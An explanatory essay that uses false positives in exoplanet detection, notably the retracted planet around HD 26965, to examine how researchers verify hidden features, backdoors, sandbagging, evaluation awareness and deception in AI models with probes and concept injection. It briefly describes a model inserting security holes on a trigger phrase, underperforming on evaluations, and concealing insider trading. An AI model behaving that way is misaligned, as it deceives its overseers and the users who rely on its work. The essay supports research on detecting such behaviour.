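# False Positives in Indirect Planet Detection and the Verification of Hidden Signals in AI Systems

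## Detecting planets and hidden properties of AI models indirectly

An exoplanet is a planet that orbits a star other than the Sun. Astronomers confirmed the first ones in 1992 around a pulsar, the dense, fast-spinning remnant of a dead star. In 1995, Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz announced the first around a Sun-like star, 51 Pegasi. The NASA Exoplanet Archive listed 6,366 confirmed planets on 11 September 2026. A later batch of 70 brought the total to 6,445, according to *(More Than) One Thousand TESS Planets!*, a notice from IPAC, the Caltech centre that houses the archive. By early November the total was 6,464.

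Astronomers have seen few of these planets directly. The NASA Exoplanet Archive also sorts its entries by discovery method. Of the 6,366 planets listed in September, 4,708 (74%) came from transits and 1,200 (19%) from radial velocity, two methods in which astronomers measure the star and infer the planet. Only 97 came from images. The remaining 361 came from a handful of rarer techniques, mostly microlensing, in which a planet's gravity briefly magnifies the light of a more distant star.

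Such inferences can be wrong, and astronomers have had to withdraw a fair number of claimed planets. Researchers who study AI models now also rely on indirect evidence when they report that a model represents some concept internally, or has a tendency or ability that its ordinary output doesn't show.

### Why astronomers can rarely photograph a planet

The Hubble Space Telescope and the largest ground telescopes are sharp enough to separate a planet like Earth from a star like the Sun if the pair is nearby. Seen from 10 parsecs away (about 33 light-years), the Earth and Sun would appear 0.1 arcseconds apart, or 1/36,000 of a degree. According to *Direct Imaging and Spectroscopy of Extrasolar Planets* (2022), these telescopes can separate such a pair out to 10 to 20 parsecs.

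The trouble is glare. A planet like the Earth shines only by reflected starlight, and Wright and Gaudi (2012), in *Exoplanet Detection Methods*, give the ratio of its brightness to the star's as

A × (planet radius / orbit radius)² × Φ

where A measures how reflective the planet is and Φ how much of its lit side faces the observer. For the Earth the squared term alone is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁹. An ideal matte sphere has A = 2/3, and when it is half lit Φ is 1/π, which brings the ratio down to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The real Earth is darker than that. This probably explains why published figures for an Earth twin differ by a factor of ten: the review *High-Contrast Imaging* (2025) gives 10⁻⁹ and *Diffraction-dominated observational astronomy* (2019) gives 10⁻¹⁰. On either figure the star outshines the planet at least a billion times over, and the star's scattered light spills across the spot where the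 planet should be.

Young giant planets are easier to image because they still glow with the heat of their formation, which can keep the planet-to-star brightness ratio near 10⁻⁶ for a few million years. Imaging works best on young, massive planets far from their stars. For nearly all other planets, astronomers infer the planet's presence from observations of its star.

### Radial velocity and transits

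The radial-velocity method measures a star's speed towards or away from us. A planet and its star both circle their common centre of mass, and the star's orbit is the smaller one by the ratio of the two masses. As the star approaches, the Doppler effect shifts its light towards shorter wavelengths, and as it recedes, towards longer ones. A star's spectrum contains thousands of dark absorption lines, so an astronomer can measure the shift of the lines on many nights, turn each shift into a speed and look for a speed that rises and falls on a fixed period. Wright and Gaudi describe the rest as an exercise in curve fitting, with six numbers to find. The size of the swing to either side of the average is K, which Hara and Ford (2022), in *Statistical methods for exoplanet detection with radial velocities*, write as

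K = (2πG / P)^(1/3) × m sin i / (m + M)^(2/3) × 1 / √(1 − e²)

G is the gravitational constant, P the orbital period, m and M the masses of the planet and star, e the eccentricity of the orbit and i its tilt. A heavy planet close to a light star produces the largest swing. The planet of 51 Pegasi, which is at least half as massive as Jupiter and has a 4.2-day orbit, moves its star at about 56 metres per second. Jupiter moves the Sun at about 12 metres per second, and the Earth moves it at 9 centimetres per second, which shifts the wavelength of its light by three parts in ten billion. Because m and sin i enter the formula only as a product, the method gives a minimum mass. For randomly tilted orbits, the true mass is typically 1.15 times that minimum.

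The transit method measures a star's brightness and looks for a dip that recurs each time a planet crosses in front. The planet blocks a share of the star's disc equal to the ratio of the two areas, so

transit depth = (planet radius / star radius)²

The dip is about 1% for Jupiter crossing the Sun and 84 parts per million for the Earth. Seen from far away, the Earth's dip would last up to 13 hours and come once a year. NASA launched the Kepler space telescope in 2009 to find such dips. According to *Kepler Mission Design, Realized Photometric Performance, and Early Science* (2010), a dip of 84 parts per million is four times the noise only if the total noise over six and a half hours stays under about 20 parts per million. The random arrival of photons contributes 14 and the flicker of a Sun-like star contributes 10, which leaves about 10 for the instrument (the three add as squares). The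 orbit must also be almost edge-on to us. The strategy report *Worlds Beyond* (2008) gives the chance of this as roughly the star's radius divided by the planet's distance from it. That is about 10% for a planet at a twentieth of the Earth's distance from the Sun, and 0.5% for one at the Earth's distance.

A transit gives a planet's radius, while radial velocity gives its minimum mass. When astronomers have both, they also know the tilt of the planet's orbit, so they can work out its true mass and density and tell whether it is rocky or gaseous. Using both methods also helps them check that the planet is real, because each method alone shows only that a planet would fit the measured curve, and other things can produce the same curve. Dark spots that turn with the star's surface can shift its spectral lines (an example of stellar activity), and a pair of background stars eclipsing each other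 can produce a shallow dip in brightness.

Small planets are hard to detect because their signals can be smaller than the noise. Hara and Ford report that the newest spectrographs, the instruments that spread starlight into a spectrum, are stable over a few nights to between 3 and 4.5 times the Earth's signal of 9 centimetres per second. The Sun's measured velocity scatters by 22 times that signal, or nearly 2 metres per second. If this scatter were independent from night to night, observers could average it away, and Hara and Ford estimate that 200 measurements would then be enough to determine the mass of an Earth twin to 20%. But spots and surface flows persist for days or weeks and recur as the star rotates, so the errors are correlated and can look periodic themselves.

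Astronomers therefore distinguish candidates from confirmed planets. In September 2026, the NASA Exoplanet Archive listed 8,148 candidates from the Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite (TESS), NASA's current transit survey. Each was a transit-like event that had passed a first inspection and appeared to come from the sky rather than from a fault in the camera. Astronomers had not yet determined whether 4,835 of them were planets or false positives.

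### What researchers look for inside AI models

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions governed by billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by small corrections over an enormous number of examples. The trained model processes an input in stages called layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next. A researcher with access to the model has one large advantage over the astronomer, because she can read every activation exactly. But the activations have no labels, and no engineer decided what each should represent, so she still has to infer what they mean.

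Researchers make several kinds of claims about what a model contains. The most modest are about features, which are patterns or directions in the activations that are said to represent concepts, such as "this text is in French" or "this statement is false". Others are about hidden behaviours, which a model shows only in some situations and which ordinary testing misses. For example, a model might write sound code for most users but insert a security hole whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. Still others are about concealed capabilities, which are things a model can do that its test results don't show. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model performs below its true ability on an evaluation, whether or not anything like intent is involved.

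The simplest tool is prompting, in which a tester writes inputs, reads the outputs, and varies the inputs until something odd appears. It needs no access to the model's internals, and what it finds is at least real behaviour. Its weakness is that it can miss rare behaviour. If a tendency appears on one prompt in 10,000, a tester who tries 1,000 prompts at random will miss it about 90% of the time.

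A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. To build one for falsehood, a researcher labels sentences true or false, runs them through the model and records the activations x at some layer. She then fits a set of weights w and a constant c so that w·x + c is positive for the false sentences and negative for the true ones. If the probe also correctly classifies sentences it wasn't fitted on, the activations contain information about truth, or at least about something correlated with truth in her sentences. But the model may not use that information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how such methods go wrong, cites experiments in which probes detected properties that had no effect on what the model did.

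A probe requires the researcher to know in advance what she is looking for, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few learned features. It approximates an activation vector x by z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ, where the directions d are the same for every input and the strengths z change with the input. There may be many thousands of directions, and training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many nonzero strengths at once. The researcher then picks a direction, collects the inputs on which its strength is highest, and names it after what they share. If they are all about bridges, she calls it the bridge feature. The training procedure guarantees a compact description of the activations but not the accuracy of the name, which is a guess that a person (or often another model) makes from a sample of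 examples.

Prompting, probes and sparse autoencoders leave the model unchanged, whereas ablation and fine-tuning alter it. Ablation removes a component or feature from the computation, typically by setting its activations to zero or to their average, so that researchers can see how the output changes. If removing a supposed French feature doesn't affect the model's French, the label is in doubt. Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further on a small set of new examples, and is useful for testing suspected sandbagging. If a model fails chemistry questions but answers hard ones after training on a few dozen examples, it probably had the ability already, because so few examples are not enough to teach it. Researchers have to judge how many examples are too few, and with a larger training set the argument fails because the training may have created the ability.

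Astronomers have no counterpart to ablation, since nobody can take a planet away and see whether the star stops wobbling.

### How many detections are real

A false positive is a report of something that isn't there, such as a planet around a star that has none or a feature in a network that lacks it. Méloux and colleagues give an extreme example in a network. They fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT, an older language model, whose weights were random, so it had learned nothing. A simple probe on its activations still predicted better than chance whether a sentence was favourable. A false negative is a real thing that the method misses. For example, transit surveys miss every planet whose orbit is tilted out of our line of sight. Ablation also has false negatives, because networks often contain several routes to the same result. Méloux and colleagues describe work in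 which removing an important component didn't change the model's behaviour, because other components took over its function.

Three rates turn these errors into arithmetic:

- The sensitivity, s, is the share of real cases that the method detects.
- The false-positive rate, a, is the share of empty cases in which the method reports a detection anyway.
- The base rate, b, is the share of all cases examined in which the thing is really there.

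None of these is the number that a reader of a discovery paper wants, which is the chance that the discovery is real. That follows by counting. Examine N cases. The thing is present in N·b of them, and the method detects s·N·b. It is absent from N·(1 − b), and the method raises a false detection in a·N·(1 − b). Divide the real detections by all detections, and N cancels:

share of detections that are real = s·b / (s·b + a·(1 − b))

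Suppose a survey covers 1,000 stars, and 10 of them have the kind of planet it is designed to detect, so b is 1%. With a sensitivity of 80%, the survey finds 8 of the 10. The false positives come from the other 990 stars.

| False-positive rate | Real detections | False detections | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| 1% | 8 | 9.9 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1 | 89% |

A test that wrongly flags only one empty star in twenty sounds respectable, and six of every seven planets it announces don't exist. People often read a 5% false-positive rate as "5% of the claims are wrong". The two numbers have different denominators, and when the thing sought is rare they can be very far apart. (Astronomers also quote a false alarm probability for a single signal, which is open to the same misreading.)

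A more sensitive method would barely help. With perfect sensitivity and the same 5% false-positive rate, the survey finds all 10 planets, but the share of detections that are real rises only from 14% to 17%. The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a detection is real equal s/a times b/(1 − b), which is 16 times 1/99 in the first row of the table. For even odds at this base rate, s/a has to reach 99, which at 80% sensitivity requires a false-positive rate of about 0.8%.

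A second test can greatly increase the share of detections that are real if its errors are independent of the first test's. If astronomers ran the 57 or so detections from the first row through such a test, with the same 80% detection rate and 5% false positive rate, about 6.4 real planets and 2.5 false ones would remain, raising the real share from 14% to 72%. But if the same starspots cause errors in both tests, most of the false detections will pass twice, and astronomers will be more confident in almost the same list.

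All of this depends on the base rate, b, and the two fields differ in how much is known about it beforehand. For some planets, geometry alone limits b. Even if every Sun-like star had an Earth twin, only about 0.5% of them would line up for us to see a transit. At that maximum base rate, with 80% sensitivity, the share of detections that are real is 7% for a false-positive rate of 5% and 80% for a rate of 0.1%. Survey planners therefore know beforehand roughly how strict such a survey has to be.

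Nobody has a comparable figure for AI models, and it isn't obvious what to count. The cases might be models, of which an auditor examines one or a few, or the thousands of directions in one sparse autoencoder, of which perhaps only one relates to deception. If an auditor believes that half of all models hide some bad behaviour, a positive result from the test with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate is 94% likely to be right. For a colleague who believes that one in a hundred do, the same result is only 14% likely to be right, so the two could disagree about whether to release the model even if they agreed on every measurement.

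The false-positive rate is easier to deal with because researchers can measure and reduce it, and astronomers have worked on this for decades. They search for periodic signals in data that contain none, try to rule out other objects that could cause a dip in a star's brightness, check the signal with a second instrument, and add simulated planet signals to real data to see who finds them. Some of these checks rely on facts about stars and orbits that have no equivalent in a neural network. Others might also work on AI models because they need only a method and a case with a known answer, which researchers can create by randomising a network's weights or deliberately training a behaviour into a model.

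## Real signals with the wrong cause

Some false planets come from noise that happens to look periodic, but others come from real signals produced by the star. Several instruments record these signals, which grow clearer as data accumulate. The star HD 26965 is a well-documented example. Between 2018 and 2024, astronomers disagreed about whether a planet or the star's rotation caused its 42-day signal, but hardly anyone doubted that the signal was there.

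### From a spectrum to a series of velocities

A spectrograph's detector counts the light arriving at each position, and astronomers first work out which wavelength each position corresponds to. Some pass the starlight through a cell of iodine gas, which adds thousands of absorption lines at known wavelengths. Others record light from a lamp alongside the starlight. They then subtract the Earth's motion around the Sun, which is about 30 kilometres per second, or more than 300,000 times the speed at which the Earth's gravity moves the Sun.

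One absorption line gives only a rough velocity, so astronomers combine thousands. They often do this by sliding a mask, which equals one at the wavelengths of known lines and zero elsewhere, along the spectrum and recording how well the two match at each offset. The resulting curve looks like a single, averaged absorption line, and its centre gives the star's velocity for that exposure. Hara and Ford say astronomers usually observe each star 20 to 1,000 times. The observations are unevenly spaced because of weather and because most stars are observable for only four to eight months of the year.

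The astronomer then fits an orbit to the series. For a light planet on a circular orbit, the formula for the semi-amplitude K (the size of the velocity swing) reduces to

K ≈ 9 cm/s × m sin i × P^(−1/3) × M^(−2/3)

with the planet's minimum mass m sin i in Earth masses, the period P in years and the star's mass M in solar masses. Doubling the planet's mass doubles K, while a period eight times as long only halves it. HD 26965 has 0.78 times the Sun's mass. A planet of 8.47 Earth masses on a 42.4-day orbit would therefore give 9 cm/s × 8.47 × 2.05 × 1.18, or about 1.8 metres per second.

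That is 20 times the Earth's effect on the Sun, and a modern spectrograph should be able to detect it. But the scatter in the Sun's velocity is slightly larger than that, and HD 26965 is about as active as the Sun, so the planet's signal would be about as large as the disturbances expected from the star.

### How a rotating star imitates a planet

Zhao, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *The EXPRES Stellar Signals Project II. State of the Field*, list the main disturbances in stars like the Sun:

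| Disturbance | Timescale | Effect on velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure waves | A few minutes | 0.1 to 1 m/s |
| Granulation (small convection cells) | Minutes to hours | 0.4 to 0.8 m/s |
| Supergranulation (large convection cells) | Hours to two days | 0.3 to 0.7 m/s |
| Magnetic suppression of convection, on the Sun | Follows the rotation | 0.4 to 1.4 m/s |
| Spots and bright regions | Follows the rotation | Up to 10 to 100 m/s, depending on the star |

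Observers can average out the pressure waves by taking several exposures over about five minutes. Effects that follow the star's rotation are the most easily mistaken for planets because they repeat over weeks, as many orbits do.

A dark spot removes light from one part of a star's disc. As the star rotates, light from the half approaching us is shifted towards the blue, and light from the receding half is shifted towards the red. On a star without spots, the two shifts cancel. When a spot is on the approaching half, it blocks some of the blue-shifted light, so the star as a whole appears to recede. Once the spot has moved onto the receding half, the star appears to approach. A spot that lasts for several rotations therefore makes the star's apparent velocity swing back and forth once per rotation.

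Magnetic regions also change a star's measured velocity by suppressing convection. Hot, bright gas rises in the middle of each convection cell, and cooler, dimmer gas sinks at the edges. Because the rising gas contributes more light, a quiet star's spectrum has a small net blueshift. Strong magnetic fields slow this motion and remove part of the blueshift, so the spectrum shifts towards the red whenever a magnetic region faces us.

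Both effects also leave traces that a planet does not. A planet shifts every line by the same velocity without changing the lines' shapes. A spot distorts a small part of the averaged line, and the distortion moves across the line as the star turns, changing the line's width and making it lopsided. Magnetic regions also emit extra light in the cores of two calcium lines near 393 and 397 nanometres. Width, asymmetry and calcium emission are the classic activity indicators, meaning quantities from the same spectrum that respond to activity but not to a planet. If an indicator varies with the period of the supposed planet, the planet is in doubt.

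Activity should also be less regular than an orbit. Active regions grow quickly, fade slowly and reappear elsewhere, so the star looks similar but not identical after each rotation. A planet's signal keeps the same period, amplitude and timing throughout the observations.

### The planet at HD 26965

HD 26965, also known as 40 Eridani A, is a quiet orange star 5 parsecs away. In *Star Trek*, the planet Vulcan orbits it, which helped make the claim of a real planet there famous.

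In *The test case of HD26965*, Díaz, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) assembled 1,111 velocities that four spectrographs recorded over 16 years. They found a clear signal at 42.36 days, which would correspond to a planet of at least 6.9 Earth masses. They required the data to be at least 10,000 times more probable under a model with the planet than under one without it, and this ratio, called the Bayes factor, came out at about 7 × 10¹⁸. Including the activity indicators in the model made the evidence stronger. The signal also had the same period and amplitude in the earlier and later parts of the data, and none of the spectrographs' own indicators had a significant peak at 42 days.

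Even so, they didn't claim a planet. They had also looked at the calcium record from the Mount Wilson Observatory, which has 1,155 observations of this star, made before most of the velocity measurements. After they removed two slow magnetic cycles, a variation of about 42.3 days remained. That could well be the star's rotation period, though there were other peaks. The enormous Bayes factor could not show whether the signal came from a planet or the star, because it compared a planet with only one description of noise and activity. If that description is wrong, a regular signal from the star counts as evidence for a planet.

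Ma, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *The first super-Earth Detection*, added 133 observations from their own survey and concluded that the star has a planet of 8.47 Earth masses with a period of 42.38 days. Their summary table lists twelve pieces of evidence, eleven of which they count in favour of the planet. The twelfth is the star's rotation period, which is between 39 and 44.5 days and uncomfortably close to the planet's orbital period.

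Several of the eleven arguments are good. Ma and colleagues found no 42-day variation in 1,550 brightness measurements over 24 observing seasons. Their simulations indicated that any spots too faint to detect would change the measured velocity by less than 0.3 metres per second. The peak in the velocity data was only 0.3 days wide, whereas simulations of activity suggested a width of about 4 days.

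Their most interesting argument used the star's ten-year magnetic cycle. The rotational variation in calcium emission was twice as large in the active phase of the cycle as in the quiet phase. If activity caused the velocity signal, it should also have been twice as large in the active phase. The HARPS spectrograph measured a signal of 1.7 ± 0.3 metres per second in the active phase and 1.8 ± 0.4 in the quiet phase.

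This is less decisive than it looks once the errors are included. Doubling the quiet value predicts 3.6 ± 0.8 for the active phase, which differs from the measured 1.7 ± 0.3 by only about 2.2 standard errors. The prediction also assumes that velocity grows in proportion to calcium emission, which need not hold for a mixture of spots and suppressed convection. The count of eleven to one is misleading too, because three of the eleven (a peak in the active phase, a peak in the quiet phase and equal amplitudes in both) describe the same thing, the signal's stability. If long-lived activity can be that stable, all three stop being useful evidence.

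Better data did not immediately help. Zhao and colleagues gave eleven teams the same spectra of four stars, including HD 26965, from the newer EXPRES spectrograph. The teams tried 22 methods for separating stellar activity from true motion. For HD 26965, six methods treated the roughly 40-day signal as activity and removed it, while eleven left it in the cleaned velocities, where it would pass for a planet. The others gave no clear answer. Low scatter in the cleaned velocities was not a reliable sign that a method was right. The five methods with the lowest scatter all treated the signal as activity, but they had removed almost all the variation in the data, and a method that does this will also remove a planet's signal. Zhao and colleagues could not tell which teams were right, because nobody knew which signals the data really contained.

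*The death of Vulcan* (Burrows, Halverson and colleagues, 2024) used far fewer observations, 63 spectra taken over five months with the NEID spectrograph, but applied better tests to them. It first checked the signal's timing. Ma and colleagues' stated error of 0.01 days per orbit adds up to less than a day over the roughly 85 orbits since their fit's reference date, so the planet they described should have been at a predictable point in its orbit. The signal was out of step by 30 to 40% of a period, or about two weeks.

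Burrows and colleagues then explained why the activity indicators had seemed unrelated to the velocity signal. Calcium emission and velocity both varied at about 42 days, but the correlation between them was only 0.38. The velocity lagged the calcium by 6.7 days, and shifting one series to match the other raised the correlation to 0.73. Such a lag is not surprising, because a spot affects the velocity most when it is well to one side of the disc, whereas a magnetic region's emission is usually strongest when it faces us. For two pure sine waves with a 42-day period, a lag of 6.7 days is an angle of 57 degrees, which multiplies the correlation by cos 57°, or 0.54. That turns 0.73 into 0.40, close to the original 0.38. A lag of a quarter of a period would reduce the correlation to zero, even if activity caused the whole signal. The velocity also lagged the other indicators, by between 4.7 and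 6.7 days. Subtracting the part of the velocity that followed the shifted calcium series removed 83% of the signal's power at the rotation period.

The line-depth test was independent of the indicators. Changes in convection affect shallow absorption lines more than deep ones, while a planet must shift them equally. Burrows and colleagues measured velocities separately for each range of line depths and found a semi-amplitude of 6.85 ± 0.91 metres per second in the shallow lines, 4.21 ± 0.46 in the intermediate lines and 3.09 ± 0.35 in the deep ones.

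This result may be biased because they kept lines whose velocities correlated with the star's overall velocity. A shallow line is noisier, so it needs a larger swing to pass such a cut. When they repeated the test with a looser selection, the shallow lines still moved more than twice as far as the deep ones. That selection also used the correlation, though, so the second test reduces the concern but doesn't remove it.

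Together, the wrong timing, the lag and the unequal lines make stellar activity a much better explanation of the signal than a planet. Burrows and colleagues could not exclude a smaller planet whose signal was masked by the activity, however. In an appendix, they added an artificial planet of 1.5 metres per second to the data and applied one of their activity corrections. The correction generally preserved the planet's signal when it was out of step with the activity, but largely erased it when the two were in step. Their conclusion therefore applies only to the specific planet claimed in 2018. *SPORES-HWO. II. Companion Mass Limits and Updated Planet Properties* (2024) reports a confident detection of the signal at 42.34 days, in 295 velocities from two instruments, and also classifies it as stellar activity.

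### When the periods coincide

In 2011, astronomers announced a planet with a 40-day orbit around HD 20794, a quiet nearby star like HD 26965, without correcting for stellar activity. With a longer series of observations, *Revisiting the multi-planetary system of the nearby star HD 20794* (2025) found a rotation period of about 39 days in the asymmetry of the star's spectral lines and identified rotation as the most plausible cause of the 40-day signal.

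However, a planet can be real even if its period matches its star's rotation. In 2015 Paul Robertson and colleagues argued that Kapteyn b, a supposed planet with a 48-day orbit, was an effect of starspots, because 48 days is about a third of its star's rotation period. As Sky & Telescope's *Kapteyn b* reported at the time, Xavier Dumusque replied that a correlation with stellar activity did not rule out a planet, and that Robertson's team had not shown that activity produced the signal. Planets are common, so some must have periods near their star's rotation period or a simple fraction of it.

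The lag can even be evidence for a planet. The star HD 85426 has a 35.7-day velocity signal and a 36.0-day variation in the depth of its averaged spectral line. *HARPS-N, TESS, and CHEOPS discover a transiting sub-Neptune and two outer companions* (2025) reports that the lag between the two was in the opposite direction to what activity should produce. A correction for activity also removed the variation in the line but left the velocity signal, as expected if a planet caused it.

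*Spectral Ratio Analysis* (2026) introduced indicators that tracked stellar activity better than the classical ones for most of the stars studied. But when the researchers added an artificial planetary signal of 5 metres per second, the new correction removed part of it, so the problem in the NEID appendix remains.

### Probes that read the wrong property

A probe on an AI model can fail in much the same way, by detecting something that only correlates with the property the researcher meant to measure.

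An early safeguard addressed the slightly different problem that a probe might learn the answer by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They also gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels were random, ELMo could not have represented them, so any success had to come from the probe memorising words. A linear probe scored about 97% on the real task and 71% on the control. A small neural network also scored 97% on the real task but reached 93% on the control, which made its result on the real task much weaker evidence about ELMo.

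Control tasks don't protect against a confounded dataset. To build a probe for evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested), a researcher might take test prompts from published benchmarks and everyday prompts from user conversations. Multiple-choice questions are much more common in benchmarks than in conversations. If 95% of the test prompts and 5% of the everyday prompts are multiple choice, a probe that detects only this format will score 95%. It would easily pass Hewitt and Liang's check, because the activations do encode the format and even a simple probe can read it.

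The remedy is to vary the two properties separately by writing both tests and everyday requests in benchmark format and in free form. With equal numbers of all four kinds, the format detector's accuracy falls to 50%. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes a controlled comparison along these lines, in which the probes mainly tracked the typical structure of benchmarks and did not carry over to free-form prompts. A high probe score on ordinary benchmark data is therefore poor evidence that models are aware of being tested, though this result doesn't show that they are unaware.

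Deception probes raise a similar question. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples, including statements a model made when told to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses.

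The transfer to new situations is real evidence, because a probe that had only learned the wording of the training instructions should have failed there. But ordinary chat is an easy comparison because it contains little about lying, so even a probe that responded to the topic of deception would rarely flag it. A harder comparison would be honest answers in conversations about fraud, or fiction in which a character lies and the user knows it. A 1% false-positive rate on recipes and homework questions is weak evidence of the rate in those cases.

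### Concept injection and the tendency to say yes

In late 2025 a similar dispute arose over whether models can report on their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used a technique called concept injection. He recorded a model's activations for a word, subtracted the average for other words, and used the difference as a direction representing that concept. He then added this direction to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

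Claude Opus 4.1 both reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, at the best choice of layer and strength. In 100 control trials without an injection it never claimed to notice one. (Zero in 100 is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%.)

The objection is that these control trials lack both an injected concept and any disturbance to the activations. If any strong disturbance makes a model more likely to answer yes, the model would say yes on injected trials and no on control trials without detecting anything. Naming the right concept is weaker evidence of detection than it seems, since researchers routinely use the same technique to make a model talk about a chosen subject. The model could say yes because its activations were disturbed, then mention oceans because the injected concept steered it toward that subject.

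Lindsey had anticipated this objection and also injected concepts while asking factual questions whose correct answer is no. The models did not become more likely to say yes, which answers the simplest version of the objection for the models he tested. A narrower version remains possible, in which the disturbance changes the answer only when the model is already unsure, as it may well be when asked about its own thoughts.

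Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, got a different result with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model. Injection pushed the model towards yes whatever the question, which accounted for its apparent success. They then replaced the yes-or-no question with a test in which they injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. It was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance, but only when they injected at early layers. A general tendency to say yes can't identify the right sentence, so the model's answers must have depended on some information about the injection.

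Detecting an injection may not count as introspection. An injection at an early layer may make a sentence read strangely, and the model could pick it out as it would a sentence with an odd word in it. The small model's bias towards answering yes doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.1 had the same bias. On balance, the experiments support some ability to detect a disturbance, but they are much weaker evidence that models can generally report their own thoughts.

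### An activity indicator for a model

An equivalent of the activity indicator would be a quantity measured from the same model on the same inputs that changes with the suspected confound but not with the claimed property. Lindsey's factual questions are close to this, because a general push towards yes should change the answers and introspection should not. For an evaluation-awareness probe, the indicator could be a second probe for benchmark format, and for a deception probe, it could be a second probe for the topic of lying.

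The history of HD 26965 suggests using the two probes with care. A low correlation between them would not show that the first is unaffected by format. Format might affect its score only in long prompts or several words after the question ends, just as stellar activity affected the star's measured velocity several days after it affected the calcium emission.

A check similar to the line-depth test might be more informative. Researchers would measure the gap in probe score between tests and everyday requests, separately for multiple-choice and free-form prompts. If the probe detects awareness of testing, both groups should show a clear gap. If the gap appears only where the benchmark style is strong, the style is probably causing it.

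Subtracting the indicator from the activations and examining what remains would be riskier. If format and awareness share a direction, the subtraction would remove both, just as the activity correction removed the artificial planet whose signal varied in step with the star.

Astronomers can treat starspots and planets as rival explanations for a signal because starspots don't cause planets, but a model may recognise a test precisely because it is in multiple-choice format. Format would then be a cause of the awareness, and an indicator that tracks format would also respond when the model is aware. Researchers can separate the two by changing the evidence available to the model. They could write a test as a casual message that only its content reveals to be a test, and an everyday request full of multiple-choice questions, such as a teacher asking for help with a quiz. A probe that detects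 awareness should score high on the casual message and low on the teacher's request, provided that the model has understood both.

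## How chance produces detections when many places are searched

Some claimed planets, unlike the 42-day signal of HD 26965, are only random noise that happened to match one of the thousands of periods an astronomer tried. An AI researcher who compares thousands of features with one behaviour can also find a match by chance. The more places she searches, the stronger a result has to be to count as a detection, and it is easy to undercount the places.

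### The periodogram

Astronomers usually search velocity data with a periodogram, a plot of how much better a periodic signal fits the data than noise alone, at each trial period. The standard version is the Lomb-Scargle periodogram, which can handle unevenly spaced observations. Hara and Ford describe it as a repeated comparison of two models:

1. Fit noise alone. Once the average velocity has been subtracted, this model predicts zero every time. Its misfit is the sum of the squared velocities, each divided by the square of its measurement error.
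2. Choose a trial period P and fit noise plus a sine wave, A cos(2πt/P) + B sin(2πt/P). With P fixed, ordinary least squares gives the best A and B directly.
3. Record how much the wave reduced the misfit, then move on to the next trial period.

The wave nearly always reduces the misfit a little, because A and B can fit some of the noise. Every periodogram therefore has a highest peak, even if the star has no planets.

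The highest peak can also be at the wrong period. Because telescopes observe a star only at night, a slow signal can produce a second peak near one day. Stellar activity can also hide a planet's peak. In Hara and Ford's example, the rotation of the star TOI-178 made its velocities and two activity indicators vary with a period of about 40 days. Adding the indicators to both models shrank the 40-day peak, and another emerged at 3.2 days, the period of one of the star's transiting planets.

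### The false alarm probability

The false alarm probability is the chance that noise alone would produce a highest peak at least as high as the one observed. A null model describes that noise by specifying what the data would look like if there were no planet. The probability is calculated for the highest peak across all the periods searched because an astronomer who finds a peak at 37 days did not set out to test that period, and would have reported an equally high peak at 12 or 90 days.

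Suppose the search covers M independent periods, and noise has a probability p of reaching the observed height at any one of them. The chance that it stays below that height at all of them is (1 − p)^M, so

false alarm probability = 1 − (1 − p)^M

With p = 0.0001 and M = 10,000, the false alarm probability is 63%. A peak with a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing at a period chosen beforehand will more likely than not appear somewhere in the search. Reducing the false alarm probability to 0.1% would require a p of about one in ten million.

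M is hard to choose because neighbouring trial periods give almost the same fit, so a finer grid adds trial periods without adding many independent ones. As a rough rule, M is the length of the observations divided by the shortest period searched, which gives 10,000 for 5,000 days of data searched down to half a day. There is no exact value when the observations are irregular. *Semi-supervised standardized detection of extrasolar planets* (Sulis, Mary and colleagues, 2022) describes the values astronomers choose for M as ad hoc.

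Simulation gives the false alarm probability without M. The astronomer keeps the real observation times, draws random velocities from the null model, computes the whole periodogram and records its highest peak. She repeats this many times. The false alarm probability is the share of runs whose highest peak is at least as high as the real one.

Astronomers often want that share to be below 0.1% or even 0.01%. If the true value is 0.01%, a thousand runs will probably contain no such peak, and ten thousand will contain one on average. Hara and Ford therefore say more than 10,000 runs are necessary. Measuring a probability of 0.01% to within a tenth of its value would take about a million runs. Formulas for the extremes of random curves take much less computation, and Hara and Ford consider them very accurate once there are a few tens of observations.

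Both the simulations and the formulas depend on the null model. Many assume white noise, which is equally strong at all periods, but the noise left after correcting for stellar activity is usually stronger at some periods than at others. Assuming white noise then leads to extra false alarms at periods where the real noise is strong and missed planets where it is weak. Sulis and colleagues call obtaining reliable false alarm probabilities under these conditions an open problem, and they connect it with disputed planets, including one around Alpha Centauri B. Their method varies the uncertain parts of the noise model between simulations to show how much a detection's significance depends on them.

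### Bayes factors and the false inclusion probability

A Bayes factor, like the one for HD 26965, is the ratio of the data's probabilities under two models, usually one with an extra planet and one without it. To find the probability of the data under a model, called the evidence, astronomers average over all the values its parameters could take:

evidence = ∫ p(data | θ) p(θ) dθ

Here θ stands for the periods, amplitudes and other unknowns, and p(θ) is the prior, which describes how plausible each value was before the observations.

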